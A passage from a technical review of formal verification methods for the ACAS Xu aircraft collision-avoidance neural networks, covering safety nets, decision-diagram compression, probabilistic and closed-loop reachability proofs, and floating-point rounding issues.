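The study compared the original ACAS Xu networks with two new designs. One has the same shape as the original, and the other has four hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons. The team trained and evaluated the new networks on the entire table because the goal was to memorise it. They had no need for the separate test data that engineers normally use to check that a network hasn't simply memorised its training examples.

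DeepPoly took 14 minutes for the original networks, and 15 and 16 minutes for the two new designs. The complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet then checked the cells DeepPoly left unresolved, which took 63 hours for the original networks, and 48 and 56 hours for the new designs. These checks took more than 99% of the total time, mostly in areas where the system orders a turn.

The safety net stores each failed cell as lower and upper limits for three inputs, which takes six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. The paper's text gives a total of 974 kB for the original networks, and 4.1 and 4.0 kB for the new designs. At 24 bytes per cell, that is about 40,600 failed cells for the original networks, or 13% of the 304,000 cells, and about 170 for each new design, or 0.06%.

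The first number is plausible, since Pagetti later counted 49,330 unproved cells for the original networks. The second is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Pagetti's adversarially trained networks left 17,977 cells unproved, a hundred times as many. Christensen and colleagues cite *Towards Certification* for safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,625 cells. (The 162 kB figure is a sixth of 974 kB, so one of the two may count one number per cell and the other all six.)

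They also cite it for how often the two designs agree with the table, which is 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Even the better design therefore gives a wrong advisory in about one table state out of 24. At that rate, a grid of this size would have more than 12,000 wrong advisories. A wrong advisory at a grid point usually makes at least one neighbouring cell fail, as in the example with the switch at 0.9, so thousands of cells should fail. The networks may do better in this slice than in the whole table, but probably not by enough to leave only 170 failures.

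The 24 bytes also cover only a cell's edges, and the safety net needs the table's advisories too. An advisory takes three bits, so those at a cell's eight corners would add three bytes. But the cells follow a fixed grid, so the controller doesn't need to store their edges. One bit per cell would mark every failure in 38 kB, however many cells fail.

The choice of format matters more with five inputs. Each cell then has ten limits and takes up 40 bytes, so the 2.4 million cells left unproved for the adversarially trained networks would need 97 MB. One bit for each of the 36.8 million cells would take 4.6 MB. Both figures are for τ = 0 only.

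Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, place this work within a structured argument for certification.

### Safety nets that store single states

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, built a safety net that stores individual table states instead of cells. It is part of openCAS, an open-source implementation of ACAS X, which runs the networks on the table's states and stores only the states where the networks give the wrong advisory. The framework includes a general file format for these sparse tables and methods for searching them quickly in flight. It also has a viewer that displays the advisories for any two inputs and updates as the user changes the others, so engineers can inspect where the networks fail.

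In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues looked for the network design that makes the whole system smallest. A larger network takes up more memory but needs a smaller safety net if it makes fewer errors. They tested networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, using three activation functions and two kinds of training target, and trained each combination five times.

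Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best results. Wider networks did not reliably make fewer errors, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. Training smaller networks to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others (one-hot encoding), instead of the table's scores, reduced the median share of states in the safety net by at least a factor of ten. One likely reason is that one-hot targets are never nearly tied, even where the table's scores are.

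*Towards Certification* found that training on scores worked better, but Christensen and colleagues point out that it tested the alternative on only one network shape.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| States where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
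| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. They take 20 and 46 microseconds per decision on a desktop processor, far less than the one second available.

The VerticalCAS safety net is large partly because its search structure uses about 280 bytes per stored state. The team estimates that a compact 17-byte format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. A few of the nine networks probably also cause most of the errors, since the median VerticalCAS network made far fewer errors than the median HorizontalCAS network in the design tests.

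The operational systems would need much more memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification of ACAS Xu would give each network about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for a HorizontalCAS network. If a network were wrong in 0.35% of those states and each took 21 bytes to store (five inputs and an advisory), the safety net would need 88 MB per network. For 40 networks that comes to 3.5 GB, nearly as much memory as the table the networks are meant to replace. The real error rate could be much higher or lower.

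This kind of safety net needs no verifier and leaves no unresolved cells, because the program can run the networks on every stored state. The guarantee covers only those states, so in flight the system must round each encounter to the nearest stored state before choosing between the safety net and the network.

### Compressing the table without networks

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which compress the ACAS Xu tables and give exactly the same advisory as the tables in every stored state. A diagram tests one bit of the state at a time and follows a different branch for 0 and 1. When two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. Many branches merge this way because the advisory is the same across large regions of the table.

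Each state takes 30 bits, with six each for the distance and the two angles and four each for τ and the two speeds. The team numbered each input's values so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, which helps branches merge. Reordering the tests also helped, cutting the diagram for the table used after a strong right turn from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The finished diagrams take up 11.9 MB altogether, or 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original table. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, so Boniol and colleagues suggest that about 94 MB per table would be a fairer comparison. On a desktop, the diagrams took an average of 0.45 microseconds per decision and the networks took 1.58. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded board, the diagrams took an average of 7.4 microseconds and the networks took 514.

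The 45 networks alone are smaller than the diagrams. But they match the table least often in states where the table's output is a turn, so a safety net would have to store many of the states that matter most. Boniol and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the networks for one table at 65 MB or more with a safety net. This is far larger than the sizes in *Towards Certification*, so the diagrams' true advantage is uncertain.

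The diagrams can handle only one intruder at a time. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder before it chooses an advisory, and the diagrams don't contain scores. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Networks trained on one-hot targets have the same problem, since they don't reproduce the scores either.

Boniol and colleagues also used the diagrams to test the table against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks. The table violates property 5 when the previous advisory was a right turn, and property 7 when it was a weak turn. Katz and colleagues applied both properties only where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and there the table satisfies them. The properties may be wrong for other previous advisories. But a safety net relies on the table wherever the network fails, so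 someone has to decide whether the advisories that violate them are acceptable.

### Removing cells from the operating domain

An engineer can also exclude the failed cells from the operating domain. This works for inputs that the operator controls. If all the failures occur at ownship speeds above 1,000 ft/s, for example, the operator can limit the system to slower aircraft.

The ownship can't prevent an intruder from approaching from a particular position or heading. If the engineer excludes the unproved cells for such an approach only on paper, the network will still have to make decisions there without a proof. The controller would need to detect these encounters and respond in some other way, such as by alerting a remote pilot, so it would still need a kind of safety net.

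Excluding a few cells can also remove a large part of the domain. For example, a speed limit removes every cell above it, including those that passed. If the speed range has 12 equal intervals and failures occur only in the highest, excluding that interval removes a twelfth of the domain, even if only 1% of its cells failed.

### Reporting the remainder as a probability

The last option is to leave some cells unproved and report how much they matter. The simplest measure is their share of the domain's volume, but this treats every input as equally likely. A probability takes into account how often each input occurs. It requires a probability distribution over the inputs, and the program sorts the cells into three groups: safe throughout, unsafe throughout and unknown. The probability that the network satisfies the property then lies between

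L = total probability of the safe cells, and

U = 1 − total probability of the unsafe cells.

The difference U − L is the probability of the unknown cells. One violating input refutes a cell but doesn't prove that the whole cell is unsafe, so a refuted cell counts as unknown until further splits separate its safe and unsafe parts.

The one-input network from the first section shows how much the distribution of inputs matters. It must advise a turn at every distance x from 0 to 6 thousand feet, but fails between 2.5 and 3.5. Suppose the program proves that the network is unsafe from 2.6 to 3.4, leaves 2.4 to 2.6 and 3.4 to 3.6 unknown, and proves the rest safe. If all distances are equally likely, the network's probability of being correct is between 80% and 86.7%. If instead only one encounter in a thousand falls between 2 and 4 thousand feet, and those encounters are spread evenly over that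 range, the probability for the same network and cells is between 99.94% and 99.96%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute such ranges for inputs that follow a normal distribution. Their program always splits the unknown cell with the highest probability. It chooses the cuts by testing sample points in that cell and concentrating on those close to the edge between safe and unsafe outputs. It stops when every unknown cell has a probability of at most 0.00001.

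On nine ACAS Xu networks and a rule adapted from property 2, the unknown cells had a total probability of 1.5% to 7.6% after runs of 47 to 386 seconds. Runs that always split the longest edge did not finish within two hours on any of the networks, and an earlier tool, ProbStar, left 4.6% to 12% unknown. For one network, the probability of obeying the rule was between 92.3% and 97.2%, which proves that it breaks the rule with a probability of at least 2.8%. The method left more unknown, 8% to 65%, on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where it used a coarser stopping limit of 0.001.

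These remainders are large by the standards of collision avoidance. In simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, the probability of a near midair collision was about 0.015% per encounter. An unproved share of 1.5% isn't directly comparable, because a wrong advisory doesn't always lead to a collision, but it is too large to support a claim of safety at that level. The distribution would also have to describe real traffic, and a normal distribution may not.

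The system makes a new decision every second, so the chance of reaching an unknown cell grows over an encounter. If each of 20 decisions has a 1.5% chance of falling in an unknown cell, up to 30% of encounters could include at least one such decision. Whether such an encounter ends in a collision depends on how the aircraft move and on later advisories.

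## Using cells to prove safety over a whole encounter

A proof about a cell covers one decision, but the system makes a new decision every second. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on and the network alternates between strong left and strong right. Each advisory obeys the rule that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, and each is defensible on its own, because the ownship can pass on either side. But each turn cancels the one before it, so the ownship's heading swings back and forth by 3 degrees while it flies almost straight at the intruder.

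A network may also give a bad advisory in some cell and still keep the aircraft apart, because its earlier advisories keep encounters from reaching that cell or its later ones correct the mistake. The test for safeable advisories accounts for the aircraft's motion but treats every position as possible, so some of the violations it finds may be in states that never occur.

Finding out whether encounters end safely requires analysing the closed loop, which is the controller and the aircraft's motion together over time. The closed loop's reachable set is all the states it can enter from given starting states. If that set contains no near midair collision, the system is safe from those starting states.

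### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

Julian and Kochenderfer build an over-approximation of the reachable set out of cells.

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin. For VerticalCAS, these are all the cells at τ = 40 seconds, when the system starts to issue alerts.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to list every advisory that the network can give somewhere in it.
3. For each advisory on the list, use the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft can be one second later.
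4. Mark every cell that this region touches, even slightly, as reachable at the next second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new set of marked cells. Stop if a marked cell contains a collision, or if the set is the same as it was one second earlier.

An intruder can also climb or descend into range when less than 40 seconds remain, so the program marks the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range again at every step. For HorizontalCAS, it does the same with the cells at the edge of the sensing range.

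The analysis assumes that every advisory on a cell's list can occur at every point in the cell, and it rounds each region outward to whole cells. Both simplifications can only add states, so if no marked cell contains a collision, the real system cannot reach one as long as the aircraft move within the assumed limits. A marked collision cell does not prove that the real system can collide, because the path to that cell may depend on the added states.

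The lists in step 2 must be complete. A missing action can invalidate the proof, because the cells it leads to may stay unmarked. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) compares three ways of listing a network's actions in 341,523 cells. It uses the mountain car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Running the network on 100 random points per cell missed one action in one cell. ReluVal found every action in 73 seconds. Reluplex took 16 hours and reported three extra actions, which occur just outside the cells it listed them for.

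### Why a set that stops changing is enough

Once τ reaches zero it stays there, so the same networks keep running and the next set of marked cells depends only on the current one. If two successive sets are identical, all later sets will be the same too. If that set contains no collision cells, this proves that the system stays safe from then on.

VerticalCAS needs this because the danger doesn't always pass when the countdown ends. If the intruder is flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, the two aircraft must stay apart vertically for as long as that lasts. The set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero for VerticalCAS, and after 115 seconds for HorizontalCAS.

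The method doesn't guarantee that the set will settle. It could instead cycle through several sets, and the same argument works if none of them contains a collision. The set settled in all the collision-avoidance experiments.

Large cells can prevent a useful result even when the set does settle. Suppose an intruder is 0 to 10 ft above the ownship, which climbs at a steady 2 to 4 ft/s. One second later, the intruder is between 4 ft below and 8 ft above the ownship, a range that overlaps the original cell. The analysis therefore keeps marking that cell as reachable indefinitely, although the real ownship would leave it within five seconds. In the mountain car problem, cells like this made the car seem to get stuck on the hillside. Julian and Kochenderfer split every cell that could reach itself until it no longer could, and proved that the car reaches the top from every starting position and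 speed. The proof still succeeded with random disturbances of up to a quarter of the car's full control input.

### A worked step for VerticalCAS

Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration. The intruder flies level. One second later,

h′ = h − v − ½a and v′ = v + a.

Take a cell with h between 100 and 110 ft and v between 0 and 2 ft/s, in which the network advises a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. In the strictest version of the model, the ownship responds with an acceleration of exactly −12.2 ft/s². The smallest possible h′ combines the smallest h with the largest v, and the largest h′ combines the largest h with the smallest v:

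- smallest h′ = 100 − 2 + 6.1 = 104.1 ft
- largest h′ = 110 − 0 + 6.1 = 116.1 ft

With cells 10 ft high, this range touches two of them, 100 to 110 ft and 110 to 120 ft. The new climb rate lies between −12.2 and −10.2 ft/s, which also touches two cells if each spans 2 ft/s. Combining the two ranges gives four marked cells in place of one.

Julian and Kochenderfer also bound the sum 2h′ + v′, in which the acceleration cancels out. The aircraft can't reach two corners of the region, and this bound removes them, but all four cells stay marked in this example.

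If the ownship keeps the same acceleration for another second, the calculation must start from all four cells. Their altitudes run from 100 to 120 ft and their climb rates from −14 to −10 ft/s, so the next altitude range is 116.1 to 140.1 ft. The upper end extends 0.1 ft into another cell, so the program marks that whole cell.

| Time | Altitudes the intruder can really have | Altitudes in marked cells |
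|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 to 110 ft | 100 to 110 ft |
| After 1 second | 104.1 to 116.1 ft | 100 to 120 ft |
| After 2 seconds | 120.4 to 134.4 ft | 110 to 150 ft |

After two seconds, the marked range is 40 ft wide, nearly three times the true width of 14 ft. The aircraft are really at least 120 ft apart, but the analysis can guarantee only 110 ft.

Rounding can move each edge of the altitude range outward by almost a full cell every second. With 10 ft cells, this could add nearly 400 ft on each side over 40 seconds, and rounding the climb rate adds more. The network counteracts some of this growth because it also advises manoeuvres in cells that were marked only because of rounding.

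### Results for VerticalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer first assumed that the ownship responds to each advisory with one exact acceleration, 12.2 ft/s² for an initial climb or descent and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. Under "clear of conflict", it could accelerate by up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. They then relaxed all these limits by the same amount until the proof failed.

| Limits relaxed by | Smallest vertical separation at τ = 0 | Smallest separation once the set settles | Proved safe |
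|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | none | no |

With the limits relaxed by 5 ft/s², an aircraft that receives an advisory to descend may accelerate downward at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². This range includes every response to such an alert in the table's model. But under "clear of conflict", the proof allows accelerations of only up to 8 ft/s² in either direction, while the table's model allows up to 10.7. The margin is also tiny, at 101 ft against a minimum of 100 ft.

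The failure at 6 ft/s² doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because over-approximation may have created the path to a collision. All these results assume the intruder flies level. Julian and Kochenderfer removed the intruder's climb rate from the networks' inputs and left climbing and descending intruders to later work.

They also modelled a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, by letting the ownship follow any of its last three advisories. With the exact accelerations, many collision cells became reachable. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot's late response again takes the aircraft the wrong way.

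Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse direction a second time. With this rule, the ownship avoided the collision region despite the delay. The proof applies to the network and the rule together, so the aircraft's software has to include both.

### Results for HorizontalCAS

The HorizontalCAS proof allows much less variation. It covers an ownship at 200 ft/s and an intruder at 185 ft/s. The intruder flies perfectly straight, and so does the ownship under "clear of conflict". In a turn, the ownship follows one exact turn rate. Under these assumptions, the analysis guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft.

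Relaxing the turn rates even slightly made a collision cell reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then recomputed the table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. These networks alert more often, and the proof for them succeeds when each aircraft's turn rate may vary by 0.2 degrees per second. That range is still narrower than those in the model behind the table, where the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second and the ownship's weak turns can vary by 0.5.

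The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the rounding let the intruder gain slightly on the ownship every second until it reached the collision region. The real aircraft could not have done this. With a faster intruder the danger may be real, because an aircraft that is free to turn can chase the ownship down. A proof for faster intruders would therefore have to limit their behaviour, for example by assuming they don't pursue the ownship.

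The proof also failed when position errors could be as large as 5% of the distance. Many of the enlarged cells contained both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis had to allow for a network that reverses the turn every second, as in the example at the start of this section. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in the table or adding a rule against repeated ones, but they report no proof with either change.

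### Checking between the seconds

Clavière and colleagues object that this method isn't fully sound, because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 700 and 600 ft/s close 1,300 ft between checks, while the collision circle around the ownship is only 1,000 ft across. An intruder could therefore fly through the middle of the circle between two checks without being detected.

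The objection is correct in general, but the first HorizontalCAS result still holds. With the aircraft flying at 200 and 185 ft/s, the distance between them can shrink by at most 385 ft per second, and every moment is within half a second of a check. A separation of 1,046 ft at every check therefore guarantees more than 850 ft in between. VerticalCAS lacks this margin when the acceleration limits are relaxed by 5 ft/s². The guaranteed separation is then 101 ft, and an aircraft climbing or descending at 2,500 ft per minute covers 21 ft in half a second.

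Clavière and colleagues follow the encounter in continuous time instead. They start with a box of positions and headings, paired with the current advisory, and repeat the following steps for each second.

1. Solve the equations of motion for the whole box at once, using a technique called validated simulation. It returns a box containing every state the aircraft can pass through during an interval, and a tighter one for the end of the interval. The program divides each second into ten intervals, because ten small boxes fit the path more closely than one large box.
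2. Bound the network's five scores over the box at the start of the second, and list every advisory that could have the best score.
3. Make one copy of the box at the end of the second for each advisory on the list. That advisory applies during the next second, so the model includes the time the controller takes to compute it.

With five possible advisories each second, one box could turn into 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds. The program avoids this by merging boxes that share an advisory into the smallest box that contains them all, which leaves at most five boxes. The computing time then grows in proportion to the length of the encounter, but a merged box may contain many states that the aircraft cannot reach.

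A starting cell passes if no box touches the collision circle and the intruder is certain to have left the sensor range within 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues made these assumptions:

- The ownship first detects the intruder at a distance of 8,000 ft.
- The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, both at constant speed.
- Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks are involved.
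- The intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as an advisory takes effect.
- The first advisory is "clear of conflict".

On these assumptions, no controller could pass every starting state. If an intruder starts directly ahead and flies straight at the ownship, the ownship flies straight for the first second and can then make a strong turn at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft pass each other after about 6.1 seconds, by which time the turn has moved the ownship only about 480 ft sideways. The smallest distance between them is about 485 ft, just inside the collision circle. This affects only a thin band of almost exactly head-on approaches, so it accounts for few of the failures.

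After two rounds of splitting the cells that failed, Clavière and colleagues proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, counting each piece by its share of the original cell. The proved share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right, and 85% to 100% for those from other directions.

They suggest that approaches from the side may be the most dangerous. Another possible explanation is that aircraft on crossing courses approach each other more slowly, so the encounter lasts longer and the boxes have more time to grow. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the study didn't search for actual collisions in the remaining 9.7%. An operator could still use the map of unproved states to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one.

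This proof covers the encounter only until the intruder leaves the sensor range, unlike a proof based on a fixed set. It also covers only one pair of speeds and one intruder path from each starting state.

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses star sets to prove ten chosen scenarios safe for a range of initial positions. In each scenario, the intruder is at the same altitude. The proofs cover the same five networks and the switching between them, but the ten scenarios don't include every possible encounter.

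### Bounding the probability of a collision

A yes-or-no analysis treats a collision that requires 40 unlucky seconds in a row the same as one that is almost certain. As the limits on the aircraft's motion are relaxed, there will usually be some combination of bad responses, however improbable, that leads to a collision. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on the probability of a collision from each cell.

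The pilot model is deliberately pessimistic. The ownship responds to the previous advisory, which adds a short delay. After an advisory to climb or descend, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upward at an eighth of gravity, accelerate downward at the same rate, or keep its climb rate.

Every collision cell has a probability of 1. For any other cell c, the program repeatedly applies

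P(c) = max_a Σ_i p_i · max_c′ P(c′).

Here a runs over the advisories that the network can give in c, p_i is the probability of the i-th response by the two aircraft, and c′ runs over the cells that this response can reach. The formula takes the worst of these advisories and, for each response, the worst reachable cell.

Suppose the network can advise either a climb or a descent in some cell, and there are three possible responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a climb advisory, the worst cells these responses can lead to have collision probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The bound for the climb is 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.020 = 0.031. If the same calculation gives 0.056 for the descent, the bound for the whole cell is 0.056, even if the network advises a descent in only one corner of it.

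As with marked cells, errors from the worst-case choices build up over time. Katz and colleagues first tested a version in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s. Adaptive splitting along the decision boundaries alone gave a useless upper bound of 1 on the collision probability. When they also split every cell from which a single response could lead to cells whose collision probabilities differed by more than 0.1, the bound fell to 0.372. Lowering that threshold to 0.005 reduced the bound to 0.0305. Further splitting cells where the choice of advisory mattered reduced it only to 0.0268, so most of the error had come from the assumption about the next cell, not from uncertainty about the network's advisory.

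For the full problem, where the intruder's climb rate can vary, the probability of a collision is at most 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight with 40 seconds to go. Across all states at 40 seconds, it is at most 0.0605, which is the bound for a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 ft below.

A bound of 6% is far too high for certification, but it applies to the worst starting cell under a pessimistic pilot model, so it is a poor estimate of the average risk in real traffic. The same model gave similar, slightly lower probabilities for the original table, so much of the 6% probably comes from the pilot model. Early in the project, the analysis also revealed an error in the input bounds used to generate the networks.

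### Bounding the network and the motion together

Cell-to-cell methods lose information every second because they replace the aircraft's possible states with whole cells. In the worked example, the altitude after two seconds is exactly h − 2v + 24.4, where h and v are the starting values. Bounding this formula once gives the true range of 120.4 to 134.4 ft, whereas rounding to cells after each second gave 110 to 150 ft. Two methods from 2026 keep such formulas across many steps.

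*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that copies the network and the equations of motion once for every time step and connects the copies into one large computation. It then bounds this computation in terms of the starting state, using the linear relaxation described earlier for individual networks. To do this, CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear part of the equations of motion between two flat surfaces, much as a verifier encloses a ReLU between two lines.

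If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the starting cell, a neuron, or the system's state at an intermediate step. For instance, it could divide all flights by whether the intruder is above or below the ownship after 15 seconds, and bound each group separately. In two tests, allowing intermediate splits made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states the same number of times.

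Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify control systems. The required property holds in eight of them. CLIPPER proved the property in six of those eight and computed reachable sets for the four problems where the property doesn't hold, which counts as solving ten. The next-best tool, CORA, solved eight.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
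|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not solved |
| Airplane (property does not hold) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | not solved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not solved | not solved |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because it can represent reachable sets as slanted shapes. CLIPPER reports them as upright boxes, which fit poorly when the set rotates.

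These results don't carry over directly to collision avoidance. In CLIPPER's model, the network's output goes straight into the equations of motion, whereas an ACAS Xu controller compares five scores, chooses an advisory and uses it to select the next network. The tests also used the forward Euler method, which approximates continuous motion in discrete steps. The proofs therefore hold only for the approximate model at separate instants, so Clavière and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

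*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) instead works backward from a target, such as a failure, to compute which inputs lead to it. It returns an inner set, in which every input leads to the target, and an outer set, which contains all inputs that do. When the target is a failure, inputs in the inner set are certain to fail, those outside the outer set are certain not to, and the rest are undecided.

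BernBRS works on networks that use Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLUs. A polynomial in Bernstein form stays between its smallest and largest coefficients, so the program can bound each neuron quickly. It refines the result by splitting the inputs or the range of values a neuron can take.

Albool and Shoukry analysed the closed loop formed by a controller and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They replaced the simulator's equations with linear approximations along a recorded run and merged these with the controller into a single network. Each 0.05-second step added two layers, so 20 steps produced 40 layers. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, BernBRS computed which states up to one second earlier lead to a fall.

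In a separate test on 108 image-classification problems, Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with an earlier method based on linear relaxation, giving both about the same time. The earlier method's inner set was empty in every case. BernBRS found an average of 2% to 85% of the true set, depending on the network, and this share generally fell as networks grew wider or deeper.

The HalfCheetah certificates apply only to the linear equations. The simulator can behave differently when the robot's feet touch or leave the ground. Albool and Shoukry checked the inner sets by replaying states from them in the simulator, but replaying individual states cannot extend the proof to the simulator. Using BernBRS for ACAS Xu would also require retraining the networks, because the existing ones use ReLUs.

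## Rounding the inputs so that every case can be run

Most verifiers prove properties of a formula that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly. The aircraft's computer rounds the result of every operation, typically to a 32-bit floating-point number with about seven significant digits, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

The result can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a computer adds 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the sum rounds to 1,000,000 and the result is 0. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 0.01. If the result were the margin by which a left turn outscores a right turn, a program that adds first would compute a tie, and one that subtracts first would advise left.

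### Proofs that fail on a real computer

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such differences can invalidate a proof. A complete verifier had proved that no small change to certain images would alter the answers of image-recognition networks. Jia and Rinard adjusted the images so that the proof only just succeeded, then searched the proved range for a change that did alter the answer. They found one in 82 of 320 cases across five common implementations, including at least one case on each.

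The risk is lower for proofs with a wide margin. An over-approximating verifier certified 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose for their narrow margins. In a cover, the risk is therefore greatest in cells where the two best scores are almost equal.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests this on a certifier that is formally verified but assumes that the network computes with real numbers. On three ordinary image networks, a simple search found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. Murray then altered the weights so that very large numbers appear inside each network and cancel out at the end. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, so a verifier that assumes real numbers cannot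 distinguish the altered networks from the originals. The altered networks stayed nearly as accurate, but 24, 204 and 370 test images, respectively, now had certificates that were false at the usual size of input change.

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region, and to require the margin to exceed this amount as well. The calculation takes milliseconds per input. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. An engineer could use the same calculation to set the lead that the earlier remedy for ties requires.

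The verification competition has dealt with rounding mainly when checking reported violations. Under the earlier rules, one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it, because a property can hold inside the box and fail just outside it. A stricter check in 2026 removed this contradiction. If a reported violation broke the property only when the organisers allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms still implicitly assume real arithmetic, and that a borderline verdict may change with how the network runs.

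Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

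*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) proves that a control loop stays safe under disturbances up to a fixed size. It then chooses a fixed-point implementation (one that keeps a set number of digits after the point) whose rounding error stays within that size.

### One case per cell

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid the problem by changing the controller. They add a step that rounds every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid before the network runs. If q(x) is the grid point nearest to x, and f is the network, the new controller computes

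f_q(x) = f(q(x)).

All inputs that round to the same grid point form a cell. The network receives the same numbers for every input in a cell, so one run determines the advisory for the whole cell. No cell is left unresolved, and the advisory can change only at the boundaries between cells. The result is also exact if the engineer runs the deployed software on the deployed type of processor, or simulates both accurately, because the test then includes any rounding inside the network.

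A network with a single 32-bit input does not need rounding, because the input already has finitely many values. Manino and colleagues ran several small networks on every 32-bit number from −2 to 3, which is about 2.1 billion runs per network. Two such inputs would have more than four billion billion combinations, so they need a coarser grid.

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original ACAS Xu training data for regulatory reasons. They trained two new networks on a modified HorizontalCAS table that included both speeds, for τ = 5 seconds and a previous advisory of weak right. They used the table's own grid:

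| Input | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Distance | 32 unevenly spaced values from 0 to 56,000 ft |
| Direction to the intruder | 41 values, 9 degrees apart |
| Relative heading | 41 values, 9 degrees apart |
| Speed of the ownship | 50, 100, 150 and 200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 50, 100, 150 and 200 ft/s |

This gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 cases. They timed a run of all the cases and compared the rounding method with the verifier ReluVal on property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is near.

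| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Time to run all 860,672 cases | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Property 9, running the grid points in its box | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Property 9, ReluVal without rounding | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |

On the large network, which has nearly six times as many weights, ReluVal took 275 times as long, while running all the cases took little more than twice as long. ReluVal has to bound the effects of every unstable neuron, and their combinations multiply. Running the network on one case does the arithmetic only once, so the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Running every case also works for any type of layer, since it uses only the network's outputs.

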